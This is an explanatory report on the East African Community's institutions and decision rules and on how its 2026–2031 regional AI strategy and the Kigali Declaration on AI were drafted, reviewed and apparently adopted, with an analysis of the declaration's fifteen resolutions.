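# The East African Community's Regional Artificial Intelligence Strategy

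## What is the East African Community, and who in it can adopt an AI strategy?

The East African Community (EAC) is an intergovernmental organisation of eight countries, which it calls Partner States: Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia. Its headquarters are in Arusha, Tanzania. Ethiopia is not a member, although some reports list it in place of the Congo.

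Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda signed the treaty founding the present Community in November 1999, and it took effect in July 2000. Rwanda and Burundi joined in 2007, South Sudan in 2016, the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022 and Somalia in March 2024, according to the East African Community's *Overview of EAC*. The three founders had belonged to an earlier Community, which collapsed in 1977. In the preamble to *The Treaty, 1999* (1999), they put much of the blame on weak political will and uneven sharing of the benefits.

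The Community's overview gives a population of 302.2 million and a combined GDP of US$312.9 billion, but those figures date from 2024 or earlier. Surf Wiki, which copies Wikipedia's data, gives higher 2024 estimates of about 343 million people and US$350 billion, or roughly US$1,000 per person. According to the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, the World Bank classes six of the members as low-income countries and two as lower-middle-income.

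The Partner States have a customs union, under which they agree to drop tariffs on each other's goods and charge a common tariff on goods from outside. Since 2010 they have also had a common market, in which goods, workers, services and capital are supposed to move freely, though in practice barriers remain. Participants in a May 2026 forum complained in their *Joint Communique of the EAC Secretary General Convening 2026* (2026) of persistent non-tariff barriers (rules and paperwork that obstruct trade), and singled out transit licences that differ from country to country.

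A regional AI strategy is a plan for what these governments would do together about artificial intelligence. Data centres and specialist training are expensive for one small economy, so neighbours may want to share them. They may also want national rules similar enough for data and AI services to cross borders. In the EAC, the power to adopt such a plan belongs to ministers, meeting either as the full Council of Ministers or as a Sectoral Council, which is made up of the ministers responsible for one field.

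### The organs of the Community

The Summit brings together the eight heads of state or government at least once a year. It gives general direction, approves protocols and appoints the Community's judges. President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda took over as chair in March 2026, as Citizen Digital's *President Ruto bows out as EAC Chair, hands over to Museveni* reported. In *Reference No. 1 of 2020* (2022), the East African Court of Justice confirmed that only the Summit can create a new institution of the Community, but let stand a temporary recruitment commission that the ministers had set up. Ministers could therefore probably appoint a temporary AI committee, but only the Summit could create a permanent regional AI agency.

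The Council of Ministers is the policy organ. It consists of each state's minister for EAC affairs and attorney general, plus any other ministers the state chooses. It meets twice a year, makes policy decisions, issues regulations and directives, and submits Bills to the regional parliament. Under Article 14 of the Treaty, it can assign a subject to a Sectoral Council drawn from its own members.

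A single Sectoral Council covers education, science, technology, culture and sports. Its meetings go through three levels. The East African Community's *Education, Science & Technology News* set out a programme for June 2024 in which senior officials met for three days, the permanent secretaries (the top civil servants in each ministry) for two, and the ministers on the last day. The full Council follows the same order, with the permanent secretaries sitting as the Coordination Committee, according to the account of the November 2026 meeting in allAfrica's *Somalia Participates in 48th Ordinary Meeting of EAC Council of Ministers* (2026). Officials at the first two levels prepare the decision, and the ministers make it.

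The Secretariat, led by the Secretary General, is the Community's executive staff. It commissions studies, coordinates policy, raises money from donors and carries out what the Summit and Council decide. It can submit a strategy to ministers but cannot adopt one.

The East African Legislative Assembly makes the Community's laws and approves its budget. Each of the eight member states' parliaments elects nine members, for a total of 72. Both the Council of Ministers and individual Assembly members can introduce Bills, and the two sides have fought over this for years. The legal scholar Kennedy Gastorn proposes amending the Treaty so that members' Bills would need the Council's approval, which it could not unreasonably refuse.

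The East African Court of Justice ruled on part of that dispute in October 2006, in *Application No. 1 of 2005*, often called the Mwatela case. The judges held that Council decisions do not bind the Assembly within its own area of work, so ministers who adopt an AI strategy cannot oblige the Assembly to pass an AI law. The judges also held that the Assembly cannot legislate where the Partner States have kept their sovereignty. A regional AI law would therefore need to be based on one of the Treaty's fields of co-operation, such as science and technology.

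The East African Court of Justice interprets the Treaty. Partner States and the Secretary General can bring cases, and so can any resident of a Partner State, normally within two months of the decision or action they are challenging. The Court also gives advisory opinions when the Summit, the Council or a Partner State asks for one.

Two specialist institutions matter for AI. The East African Science and Technology Commission (EASTECO), in Kigali, promotes and coordinates science, technology and innovation across the bloc. Its work includes regional conferences, innovation competitions and a science policy for 2023–2033. The Inter-University Council for East Africa (IUCEA) coordinates higher education. It is older than the present Community, having survived the collapse of the first one. Until March 2025 it ran a three-year digital skills project with the German development agency GIZ. Both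 institutions can draft, advise and train, but they cannot commit a government to anything and are bound by Council decisions.

### Which decisions bind a Partner State

Under Article 16 of the Treaty, the Council's regulations, directives and decisions bind the Partner States. The Council can also make recommendations and give opinions, but the article's operative text mentions neither, although its heading includes the word "Recommendations". The judges in the Mwatela case called this mismatch inelegant drafting and wanted it corrected.

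Article 8 requires each state to give the Community's legislation, regulations and directives the force of law in its territory. It also gives Community laws precedence over similar national ones on matters of implementing the Treaty. Ordinary Council decisions are not among the instruments that states must give the force of law. On this wording, a decision to adopt an AI strategy would bind a government in its dealings with other member states, but would give a company or citizen little to rely on in a national court.

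Enforcement is weak. Another state or the Secretary General can start a process that leads to the Court, and the Summit can impose sanctions on a defaulting state. But the Summit decides by consensus, and Article 148 excludes the accused state's views only in decisions on suspension and expulsion. A state facing a lesser penalty could apparently block it.

A Sectoral Council's decision counts as a decision of the full Council under Article 14, provided that the meeting was properly constituted. The Mwatela case concerned a September 2005 meeting at which the Sectoral Council on Legal and Judicial Affairs resolved that the Council should withdraw two Bills from the Assembly, one of them on IUCEA. Uganda had sent its attorney general, but Kenya had sent its solicitor general and Tanzania a deputy attorney general, neither of whom was a minister. The judges ruled that the meeting was not a lawful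 Sectoral Council and that its decisions were invalid.

The full Council sometimes adopts a Sectoral Council's decisions a second time, although Article 14 does not require it to. The East African Community's *EAC Gazette No. 18* (2012) records the Council doing this, by numbered decision, with decisions made by the ministers of EAC affairs and planning. One document can therefore have two plausible adoption dates, which is relevant to the ministerial meetings of October and November 2026.

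### How consensus works

The Summit and the Council both decide by consensus, under Articles 12 and 15. If the leader of any delegation to the Council records an objection to a proposal, the ministers cannot proceed with it. Unless the delegation withdraws the objection, the proposal goes to the Summit, where the presidents must also reach consensus.

A *Protocol on Decision Making by the Council of the East African Community* (2001) would limit the consensus requirement to policy decisions, Bills, the budget and some other matters, and allow a simple majority for the rest. The Ugandan legal database ULII marks it as not in force, although the regional court has treated it as one of the governing texts. The uncertainty hardly matters for an AI strategy, which is a policy decision and needs consensus whether or not the protocol is in force.

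In 2008 the ministers asked the East African Court of Justice whether consensus required every state to agree. In *Advisory Opinion No. 1 of 2008*, delivered in 2009, the court said it did not. The judges found that the Treaty did not define consensus, and that although the organs had for years treated it as unanimity, nothing in the text supported this practice. They declined to say how many states must agree and advised the states to amend the rules.

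The habit caused problems. allAfrica's *What's Next for EAC Defaulters?* reports that a proposal to let traders leave goods at ports for longer than 21 days failed because one country did not support it.

The same advisory opinion offers a way around some of these blockages. The judges distinguished agreeing on a policy from carrying it out. They gave the example of all the states agreeing to build a highway, with two starting in the first year, one in the second and two in the third. The Treaty calls this "variable geometry". The states must agree by consensus to use it, and the judges wanted it kept as an exception. It would allow eight governments to adopt one AI strategy and the readier ones to start carrying it out first.

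In March 2026 the Summit tried to loosen the rules, but accounts of what it decided differ. The Star's *EAC adopts new contribution formula as Ruto announces major reforms at summit* (2026) reports that Kenya's president, William Ruto, announced that decisions could pass by consensus or by a two-thirds majority. The Citizen's *Museveni takes over from Ruto as EAC summit makes key changes* puts the required majority at 65 per cent. The Somali National News Agency instead described a new quorum of two-thirds of the Partner States for meetings of all organs and institutions. The BizLens, a Tanzanian outlet, added that the quorum applied immediately. With eight members, both two-thirds and 65 per cent round up to six states.

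The number of states needed to hold a Council meeting is legally separate from the number needed to approve a proposal. The Council's old quorum, a minister from every state, was set in its rules of procedure, which the ministers can change themselves. The consensus requirement is in the Treaty, and every Partner State must ratify an amendment. The May 2026 communique urged the EAC to speed up amending the Treaty to match the Summit's directives, which suggests that the states had not yet done so. Until they do, the safer reading is that six states can hold a valid meeting, but any delegation present can still block a proposal by objecting.

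### Declarations, strategies, directives, protocols and Acts

The title of an EAC document is a rough guide to its legal weight.

| Instrument | Who makes it | EAC example | What a Partner State must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Ministers or heads of state | Kigali Declaration on AI (2026) | Honour a political promise; the declaration alone creates no legal duty |
| Strategy | Council or Summit | Seventh EAC Development Strategy (2026/27–2030/31) | Bring national plans into line |
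| Directive | Council or Summit | Order to resolve reported non-tariff barriers by 30 June 2026 | Carry out the specific instruction |
| Protocol | Summit approves, states sign and ratify | Common Market Protocol (2009) | Ratify it, then make national law fit |
| Community Act | Assembly passes, heads of state assent | EAC Customs Management Act (2004) | Apply it as law |

Article 16 does not list declarations or strategies. They can still gain some force if ministers adopt them through a formal Council decision, though how much depends a good deal on the wording. A decision that requires states to pass a law by a given date leaves them less discretion than one that encourages cooperation. The Seventh Development Strategy is relatively firm, because member states must align their national development plans with it, according to HapaKenya's *Key takeaways from the 25th Ordinary EAC Heads of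 State Summit* (2026).

A directive is more specific, but a deadline does not guarantee results. The Summit issued its directive on trade barriers in March 2026. On 30 November, five months after the deadline, the Council was still trying to strengthen the law on the same problem. *EAC ministers move to strengthen law against cross-border trade barriers* (Akankwatsa, 2026) reported that the Council had adopted an amendment Bill and cleared it for submission to the Assembly.

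Protocols are more binding because they become part of the Treaty once in force. The *Protocol on the establishment of the East African Community Common Market* (2009), for example, is the legal basis for free movement in the bloc. But ratification can take years. The three founding states concluded a protocol on IUCEA in September 2002, and Kenya had still not ratified it three years later, according to the record of the Mwatela case.

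A Community Act is the closest thing the bloc has to ordinary legislation. The Assembly passes a Bill by majority vote, but the heads of state must then assent. If they don't assent within three months, the Bill returns to the Assembly. Even if the Assembly approves it again, a single president can block it by withholding assent. Once an Act is in force, Partner States must apply it, which depends on their having given Community law effect at home. Tanzania has a statute for this, the *Treaty for the Establishment of the East African Community Act*. In March 2026 the Summit pressed the three newest members, the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan, to bring the EAC's treaties into their national law, HapaKenya reported.

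## How was the strategy drafted, and have ministers adopted it?

Ministers probably adopted the EAC Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2026–2031) in Kampala at the end of October 2026. The only evidence is one news report, and two weeks later another outlet still described the strategy as a draft. EASTECO and the EAC Secretariat had prepared the text with German support, and experts from the eight Partner States had reviewed it.

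### From a science policy to a draft

AI first appeared in the EAC's plans in the bloc's science, technology and innovation policy for 2023–2033, which lists it as a focus area along with big data, biotechnology and space science. Sibomana, Mukanyiligira and colleagues note this listing in *Artificial Intelligence for a Resilient, Inclusive and Innovative East Africa* (2026), the official report of that year's regional science conference in Kigali.

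On 12 August 2024, IUCEA and EASTECO held a workshop in Arusha on creating a regional alliance for digital skills and AI research. The East African Community reported that the German agency GIZ supported the workshop. GIZ's project page, *East African Digital Skills, AI Research and Innovation Alliance*, lists common AI standards and policies among the things the region lacked. This alliance appears to be the programme that the organisers launched in Kigali on 30 March 2026 as the EAC AI Alliance.

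No account gives a date for the start of drafting. On 28 January 2026, the East African Community's *EASTECO and IUCEA to Host 4th Regional Science, Technology and Innovation Conference* (2026) listed advancing the regional AI strategy among the aims of the coming conference. By the end of March there was a draft with seven "strategic pillars", so much of the writing probably took place between the Arusha workshop and March 2026.

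Accounts differ slightly on who wrote the strategy. Fortunate Muyambi, EASTECO's deputy executive secretary, said his institution had the mandate to develop it. According to a later news report, the Secretariat wrote it, working with EASTECO. Neither account names the individual drafters or consultants, or gives the cost of the work.

Germany's development ministry contributed through GIZ, which supported the Arusha workshop, the Kigali conference and the validation workshop in Kampala. GIZ also gave opening remarks at the session in Kigali where officials discussed the draft. It is unclear how much GIZ staff shaped the text.

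### The review in Kigali

EASTECO and IUCEA had planned the Kigali conference for 4–6 March 2026 but moved it to 30 March–1 April. Kigongo, a journalist at Uganda's *New Vision*, gave the later dates in an article published beforehand. The conference drew 475 registered delegates from 18 countries, and another 977 people registered to follow online.

The Digital Leaders Forum, a regional body of officials and other stakeholders, discussed the draft on 31 March at its first meeting. Refining the draft was one of the forum's three tasks, according to EAC Germany's *The East African Community Takes a Defining Step* (2026), published on a website about German cooperation with the bloc.

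Sibomana and colleagues record strong support for the strategy from the Partner States, along with requests for better baseline data, measurable indicators and clearer plans for implementation and financing. Participants also wanted to go beyond validation to "active co-creation". Some may have felt that the organisers wanted their approval more than their ideas. The forum asked the Democratic Republic of the Congo to send further written contributions.

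The forum recommended finalising and validating the strategy, with a timetable for submitting it to "relevant regional bodies", which it did not name.

On 1 April, ministers responsible for ICT, science and EAC affairs, or their representatives, endorsed the Kigali Declaration, a political commitment on AI, while the strategy was still a draft. According to the conference report, differences between the countries were a strong argument for higher organs of the Partner States to discuss some of the resolutions further, using the EAC's existing protocols and regional committees.

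### The validation workshop in Kampala

The Secretariat and EASTECO then held a two-day validation workshop at Hotel Africana in Kampala, with GIZ support under the EAC AI Alliance. Okitela gives the fullest account in *EAC regional validation meeting discusses AI strategy implementation*, but reports only that the workshop opened on a Monday, without giving the date.

The validation workshop most likely took place on 4–5 May 2026. It must have followed the Kigali forum, which was still calling for validation on 31 March. On 5 May, EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026) described the EAC as finalising the strategy, and said that the strategy's validation marked a move "from ambition to implementation". This is consistent with a workshop that opened the day before, but also with one held in April.

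The participants were experts from the eight states and representatives of regional institutions, universities and other stakeholders. Okitela reports that they unanimously agreed the strategy would have to draw on infrastructure in the Partner States, and does not mention any public consultation on the draft.

According to the concept note, a planning document, the workshop was expected to produce an agreed text, along with commitments on priorities, financing and technical support, and a roadmap setting out responsibilities, timelines and approximate resource needs. Those commitments and the details in the roadmap were among the gaps that participants had pointed out in Kigali. Okitela was writing from the opening day, so the article does not show whether the workshop filled them.

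ITWeb's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy* reported that the EAC had validated the strategy, and paraphrased Muyambi as describing a shift from technical drafting to collective regional ownership. It did not mention a budget or a roadmap.

According to the concept note, the next step after validation was to submit the strategy to "the relevant Sectoral Council" for formal adoption.

If the May dates are right, the draft then waited almost six months. The meeting schedule of the Sectoral Council responsible for education and science may explain much of the delay. The council held its 19th meeting in June 2024 and its 21st in October 2026, an average of about one every 14 months.

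In the meantime, a panel at a regional education conference in Nairobi in late August discussed how the strategy and the Kigali Declaration could help countries cooperate on finance and access to computing. The panel included speakers from EASTECO, IUCEA, Microsoft and the Equity Group Foundation, the charitable arm of a Kenyan bank. Education ministers also met privately at the conference and agreed to advance national AI governance frameworks. EAC Germany's *From AI Ambition to Implementation* (2026), an account of the conference published on 4 October, does not report that ministers had adopted the strategy.

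### The October meeting

The 21st Sectoral Council on Education, Science and Technology, Culture and Sports met in Kampala from 27 to 31 October 2026. *EAC ministers approve AI module for university students* (2026), in Uganda's *Observer*, reported that the ministers adopted strategies on AI, digital transformation and biotechnology at the meeting. They also made several decisions on AI in universities and teacher training.

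There are good reasons to believe this report. It gives the dates and venue, describes about a dozen separate decisions, and quotes the chair, Uganda's junior education minister Phyllis Chemutai. Its wording also varies between decisions. The ministers "approved" a university module, "endorsed" three instruments for teacher education and "adopted" the strategies, so the writer may have been working from the meeting's own list of resolutions.

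That wording cannot settle the legal question, because even official EAC documents use terms like "endorsed" and "adopted" loosely. Sibomana and colleagues write in one place that ministers endorsed the Kigali Declaration and in another that they adopted it.

The Observer also does not say whether the ministers changed the draft, attached conditions or set deadlines for governments. It does not list who attended either, which matters because the Mwatela ruling showed that a Sectoral Council's decisions can be invalid if countries send officials in place of ministers. Nothing suggests that happened here, but only an attendance list could rule it out.

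No signed report of the October meeting appears to be public, and no other outlet is known to have reported the adoption independently.

### Why did a later report still describe a draft?

On 17 November, Whitehead (2026) wrote in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*, on the African technology site iAfrica, that member states were working towards a common approach, "with a draft EAC Artificial Intelligence Strategy before ministers". If the October report was right, the ministers had adopted that draft more than two weeks earlier.

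The simplest explanation is that the iAfrica item was out of date. Its description would have been accurate at any time from the submission of the draft until the end of October. The item is very short, and its summary omits which ministers had the draft and when they would meet. Delays are common in coverage of this subject. EAC Germany, for example, published its account of the Nairobi conference more than five weeks after the event.

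Another possibility is that the strategy still had to go to the full Council of Ministers. This would fit the timing, since the Council's 48th meeting opened in Kampala on 23 November, six days after the iAfrica item appeared. The Council also sometimes adopts a Sectoral Council's decisions a second time. Both reports could then be correct, because one set of ministers would have adopted the strategy and the full Council would have been about to consider it.

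But the organisers do not seem to have planned for a second approval. Their concept note named a Sectoral Council as the body to formally adopt the strategy and, in Okitela's account, mentioned no later stage.

A decision from 2024 also suggests that the Sectoral Council's approval can be enough. Space in Africa's *The 19th SCESTCS Approves the EAC Regional Space Science and Technology Strategy* (2024) reported that the Council had approved a regional space strategy "for implementation". The EAC formally launched that strategy about 21 months later, at the Kigali conference, when about half of its 2023–2028 term had passed. A similar gap between adoption and launch could leave journalists unsure about the AI strategy's status.

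A third explanation is that a different group of ministers was considering the draft. ICT ministers are a plausible candidate because they have an interest in AI and helped to endorse the Kigali Declaration, and the concept note did not specify which Sectoral Council was "relevant". But there is no report of ICT ministers discussing the strategy in October or November.

The ministers for trade, industry, finance and investment did begin a meeting around 10 November, a week before the iAfrica item. In *EAC Ministers use the 49th SCTIFI meeting to advance regional trade*, Said (2026) listed the subjects as trade, investment, competition and economic cooperation, and did not mention AI. This explanation has the least support of the three.

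### Did the full Council take it up?

The 48th Council meeting could have settled whether ministers had adopted the strategy. Senior officials opened it on 23 November, with permanent secretaries due to meet on 27 and 28 November and ministers on 1 December, according to Channel Africa's *EAC officials meet in Uganda to boost regional trade*. The agenda included "digital growth". The ministers took their decisions on 30 November, a day earlier than planned.

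InAfrika's *EAC ministers back trade-barrier bill for regional assembly* (2026) describes two of those decisions, the Bill on non-tariff barriers and a framework for coordinating social-security benefits for workers who move between member countries. It does not mention AI.

InAfrika links to a 2 December account by Uganda's Ministry of East African Community Affairs, and the link text mentions a "broad policy package" on trade, mobility and digital matters. The Council may therefore have made a decision on the digital transformation strategy, the AI strategy or another digital project.

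The lack of news about AI is weak evidence that the Council did not discuss it, because reporters cover only a few of the Council's decisions. According to EAC figures reported by Channel Africa, the first 47 meetings produced 3,697 decisions and directives, or nearly 80 per meeting. Governments and EAC bodies had fully implemented 2,587 of these, about 70 per cent, and had not implemented 272 at all.

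If the Council approved the strategy on 30 November, the strategy would have two adoption dates a month apart. If the Council did not consider it, the October decision should still stand, because the Treaty does not require a second approval. The October decision would not count as adoption, however, if that meeting only recommended the strategy to the full Council and the Observer reported this as adoption. Nothing published so far suggests this happened, but no available document rules it out.

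As of the start of December 2026, it therefore seems most likely that the Sectoral Council adopted the strategy in the last week of October. The iAfrica item was probably either late or referring to the approaching Council meeting. The signed report of the October meeting would show whether this is right, and whether the ministers gave governments specific tasks.

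## What do the strategy and the Kigali Declaration propose?

The EAC does not appear to have published its AI strategy, whether the draft that officials discussed in March 2026 or the text that ministers seem to have adopted in October. Officials and reporters have described it only in outline. The Kigali Declaration is public. Sibomana and colleagues print all 15 resolutions in the conference report, and the East African Business Council (EABC), which represents companies in the region, offers a download on its *4th EAC Regional Science, Technology and Innovation (STI) Conference* (2026) page.

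### What officials have disclosed about the strategy

The March draft proposed an integrated regional AI ecosystem with seven "strategic pillars". The conference report does not list the pillars, and no other public account is known to do so. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 African countries endorsed in Kigali in April 2025, also has seven: talent, data, infrastructure, markets, investment, governance and institutional cooperation. That list appears in the *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026) from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Nobody involved has said that EASTECO borrowed the continental list.

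EAC Germany gave the fullest description of the proposals in May 2026. It said the eight governments would align their AI policies, let data move across borders, collaborate on research, and invest together in infrastructure and skills. The main purpose is to avoid duplicate spending.

Employment gets the most emphasis. EAC Germany calls the future of work the region's most pressing structural challenge and expects, without citing a source, that up to half of jobs will require digital skills by 2030. The proposed response is to match education more closely to employers' needs.

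Other officials have described the strategy's contents similarly. At the Kigali conference, Andrea Ariik Malueth, a deputy secretary general of the EAC, named skills, infrastructure, research and regulation as the main issues. Fortunate Muyambi of EASTECO told Okitela that the strategy would modernise the use of AI and offer guidelines to prevent misuse. The organisers of the Kampala workshop listed bias, loss of privacy, job displacement and digital inequality as risks.

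Nobody has disclosed what governments would do about any of these risks. For job displacement, the public descriptions fit policies as different as paying for retraining, supporting people who lose their work, and restricting some kinds of automation.

The priority sectors are also a little uncertain, but public administration, healthcare and agriculture are the safest guess because two sources list them. CIPIT names those three, citing a planning document for the March conference. The Observer also lists education and industry, but its list covers the AI, digital transformation and biotechnology strategies together.

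EAC Germany gives examples of what the strategy might mean in practice. A tea farmer in Kericho, in western Kenya, could get local weather forecasts and advice on fertiliser and other inputs. Clinicians could diagnose patients and allocate resources faster during an outbreak. A master's student in Tanzania could follow a more personalised course, and an entrepreneur could find customers in neighbouring countries.

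These are illustrations without budgets or dates. Most do not obviously need a regional strategy. For example, a Kenyan ministry or company could provide the farmer's forecasts on its own. The entrepreneur more clearly needs one, because selling across borders depends on other countries' rules.

CIPIT adds two aims that do need cooperation: countries with less capacity should also benefit, and the EAC should take a common position when other governments negotiate global AI standards. Neither aim has a published mechanism for achieving it.

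### How does it fit with the Digital Transformation Strategy?

The AI strategy is meant to complement a broader plan, the EAC Digital Transformation Strategy (2026–2030). EAC Germany's *EAC Secretariat Accelerates Efforts Towards Comprehensive Regional Digital Transformation Strategy (GIZ)* (2024) lists six areas in an earlier version of that plan: connectivity and infrastructure, skills and innovation, the digital economy, laws and policies, digital public infrastructure, and emerging technologies. AI fits best under emerging technologies, so the AI strategy looks like a detailed treatment of one part of the broader plan.

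The wider plan is a digital single market, in which payments, online trade and government services would work across the bloc. As of June 2026 this was some way off. EAC Germany's *From Strategy to Implementation* (2026) reported that digital systems were not fully compatible, that cross-border payments were still expensive, and that many government platforms were not connected to one another.

AI services would depend on much of the Digital Transformation Strategy. A lender using AI to assess traders in both Uganda and Rwanda, for example, would need payment records in compatible formats, reliable connections and a lawful way to move the data. The Digital Transformation Strategy should provide these foundations, while the AI strategy would deal with computing power, specialist skills and the responsible use of AI.

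The two plans overlap on skills, infrastructure and harmonised rules. No public document explains which plan takes precedence on data sharing, for example, or which institution leads. Their outside support differs. An EU-funded programme that began in June 2026 focuses on e-commerce, electronic payments, online government and cybersecurity rather than AI. The AI strategy has the German-supported EAC AI Alliance instead.

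In the preamble to the Kigali Declaration, ministers cited both strategies as "guiding frameworks", almost seven months before the October meeting that reportedly adopted them.

### What did ministers resolve in Kigali?

The listed speakers at the ministerial session that endorsed the Declaration on 1 April came from Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda.

Three of the resolutions concern regional bodies. In resolution 2, the ministers promised to support the skills, research and innovation work of the EAC AI Alliance, which had launched two days earlier. In resolution 8, they resolved to set up a Digital Leaders Forum to align national efforts with regional priorities. The forum had already met for the first time the day before.

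Resolution 3 is more ambitious. The ministers want a Regional Centre of Excellence for Emerging Technologies to coordinate AI policy, research, infrastructure and skills across the bloc. Its work would overlap with that of the forum and the Alliance, and the Declaration does not divide responsibilities among the three.

It is also unclear what kind of institution the centre would be. EAC Germany's account of the conference's opening described a planned AI centre of excellence that would grow out of a network of universities. Ben Ruhinda of IUCEA outlined something similar, a federated network for AI education and research. Universities could run courses and joint research, but they would be an odd choice to coordinate government policy or data-centre investment. The ministers would probably need the Summit to create a new permanent institution, though housing the centre inside EASTECO or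 IUCEA might avoid that step.

Resolution 15, on global and regional partnerships, does not name any partners.

In Resolution 4, the main one about money, the ministers resolved to establish a Regional AI Technologies Fund to support research and help turn it into products. The fund would use blended finance, which combines public or donor money with private investment. The ministers also promised to develop "bankable" projects, meaning projects that are sound enough for lenders and investors to consider.

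In the Kigali Declaration, the ministers resolved to establish an AI fund but gave no amount. *The EAC Multi-Million AI Fund* (Nkurunziza, 2026) reported that the member states had launched the fund, but the Declaration does not support that claim or the "multi-million" in the title.

Resolutions 6, 7 and 9 cover infrastructure and data. In resolution 6, the ministers promised to develop shared computing capacity, data centres, cloud systems, innovation hubs and networks, to reduce duplication. Benamara (2026), in *East African Community Unveils Regional Framework to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence Development*, wrote that they had "agreed to invest" in this infrastructure. That sounds firmer than the original, in which no government pledged money. The resolution does not mention electricity, although participants at the Digital Leaders Forum had called energy a key requirement the day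 before.

Resolution 7 combines harmonised data governance with coordinated investment in digital infrastructure, so it partly repeats resolution 6. In resolution 9, the ministers committed to AI sovereignty, meaning control over the data, computing and models that AI systems depend on. They want local datasets, models for African languages and local cloud services. Kampala Post's *EAC Countries Agree to Create Regional AI Fund, Push for Digital Sovereignty* describes this as training systems on East African data, storing them on regional infrastructure and having local institutions govern them.

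Resolutions 1, 10 and 11 are about policies and rules. The ministers agreed to support national AI policies that align with the regional strategy, which was then unfinished. They also agreed to treat AI as a priority in industrial policy and include it in development plans. Participants in an earlier conference session had argued that this would stimulate demand and attract private capital.

In Resolution 11, on responsible AI, the ministers favoured transparency, accountability, alignment with international standards, and risk-based regulation, under which more dangerous uses face stricter rules. They did not specify which standards, or which uses they consider high-risk. The Declaration does not mention privacy, consumer protection or who should pay when an AI system causes harm, though a panel had debated who should pay on the opening day.

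The other four resolutions deal with skills and research. Resolution 5 proposes common curricula, certification and accreditation, and resolution 14 proposes closer links between universities and industry. In resolution 12, the ministers promised incentives, new financing and changes to public purchasing to keep skilled people in the region. Conference speakers had complained that rigid purchasing rules often disadvantage local innovators. Changing those rules may be one of the easier promises to act on, because governments control their own purchasing and could start without a regional fund.

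Resolution 13 covers open science (sharing papers, data and code), indigenous knowledge and better research funding. According to Science for Africa Foundation's *Open Research proposals adopted in East Africa's AI declaration* (2026), it came from a conference side event that the foundation and the African Union's development agency held on 31 March. Ministers endorsed the result the next day. If other resolutions were drafted as quickly, that would help explain why they contain so little detail.

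None of the 15 resolutions includes a deadline, a sum of money or a measure of success.

| Group | Resolution | Responsible body? | Deadline? | Sum? | Measure of success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bodies | 2. Support the EAC AI Alliance | Yes, the Alliance | No | No | No |
| New bodies | 3. Establish a Centre of Excellence | Partly: the centre, but nobody to set it up | No | No | No |
| New bodies | 8. Establish a Digital Leaders Forum | Partly: the forum, but nobody to convene it | No | No | No |
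| New bodies | 15. Form global and regional partnerships | No | No | No | No |
| Money | 4. Establish a Regional AI Technologies Fund | No | No | No | No |
| Infrastructure and data | 6. Develop shared AI infrastructure | No | No | No | No |
| Infrastructure and data | 7. Harmonise data governance | No | No | No | No |
| Infrastructure and data | 9. Promote African AI sovereignty | No | No | No | No |
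| Rules | 1. Support aligned national AI policies | No | No | No | No |
| Rules | 10. Make AI an industrial policy priority | No | No | No | No |
| Rules | 11. Promote responsible AI governance | No | No | No | No |
| Skills and research | 5. Build skills through common standards | No | No | No | No |
| Skills and research | 12. Retain talent and support local innovation | No | No | No | No |
| Skills and research | 13. Reform research and promote open science | No | No | No | No |
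| Skills and research | 14. Link universities and industry | No | No | No | No |

The conference report goes slightly further than the Declaration. It leaves the conference's resolutions to individual institutions, mainly the organisers (EASTECO and IUCEA), who are to report back at the next conference, due in Tanzania in March 2028. However, neither organiser can make a government act.

The previous conference, held in Nairobi in 2024, produced 30 resolutions. In Kigali, ministers heard that progress varied between countries and received a list of initiatives, including training, science scholarships and a student mobility programme. The published account does not say how many of the resolutions had been completed.

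Some ministers seemed aware of the problem. Rwanda's minister of state for foreign affairs, Usta Kaitesi, said that declarations must be more than symbolic. *East Africa agrees on 15 resolutions to advance AI* (Daniel, 2026) reported that South Sudan's information minister, Ateny Wek Ateny, promised to work with his country's ministries for higher education and EAC affairs.

### What did the Partner States think of the draft strategy?

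At the first meeting of the Digital Leaders Forum, the organisers presented it as a structure linking national and regional bodies. Participants asked who would represent universities and research institutions, and requested places for women, young people and the private sector. They also warned against duplicating other bodies and wanted the forum to align with the African Union's AI council. The membership questions were still open when ministers endorsed the forum the next day.

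The Partner States strongly supported the draft but wanted baseline data, indicators and clearer financing. Baseline data would show the region's starting point, such as how many AI specialists and how much computing capacity it has. Indicators would specify what to measure afterwards. Without both, governments might be unable to tell in 2031 whether the strategy had made a difference.

Countries also put forward their own priorities, including local-language models, data management, infrastructure and training. The published summary by Sibomana and colleagues does not record which country proposed which priority, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, South Sudan and Kenya want different things from a regional strategy.

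Participants preferred a mix of national and regional infrastructure investment to eight separate systems, and wanted to tie that investment to specific uses in fields such as agriculture, health and logistics. Presenters argued that investors find regional projects more attractive than national ones, provided that the rules are compatible and ownership is clear.

The forum therefore recommended choosing a few flagship projects. This would also answer some of the criticism of the draft, because three or four projects are much easier to cost and measure than an entire "AI ecosystem".

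It is unknown whether later versions of the strategy contain these improvements. The roadmap planned for the Kampala workshop would have dealt with some of them, but Okitela's account does not mention baseline data or indicators. In May, EAC Germany described mobilising investment as part of the next phase, which suggests the money was not yet in place. Neither The Observer's report of the October meeting nor Whitehead's November item covers any of these points.

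### Musenero's case for owning AI

Monica Musenero, Uganda's science minister, made the conference's most developed argument for AI sovereignty in her ministerial keynote. She argued that knowledge and data are replacing land, labour and capital as the main sources of economic value, but that much of Africa's data goes unused or benefits outsiders. If East Africans adopt AI without owning any of it, she argued, they will pay for the services while the profits go elsewhere.

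Musenero blamed four weaknesses: fragmented national policies, inadequate computing infrastructure, poor data sharing and weak consumer protection. She then made five proposals:

1. Create a regional governance body, such as an EAC AI Council, and harmonise policies to form a single digital market.
2. Invest in "sovereign" cloud and computing infrastructure.
3. Develop a framework for exchanging data across borders.
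4. Support local innovation, including locally developed AI models.
5. Create a "Made-in-EAC" AI brand and promote it through trade partnerships.

Musenero cited the Standard Gauge Railway and the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, two very large regional projects, as models for the ambition required. She also mentioned Uganda's work on AI studios and better national datasets.

Much of this has a counterpart in the Declaration, particularly the shared computing, local models and harmonised data governance. The Declaration does not include the AI Council or the regional brand.

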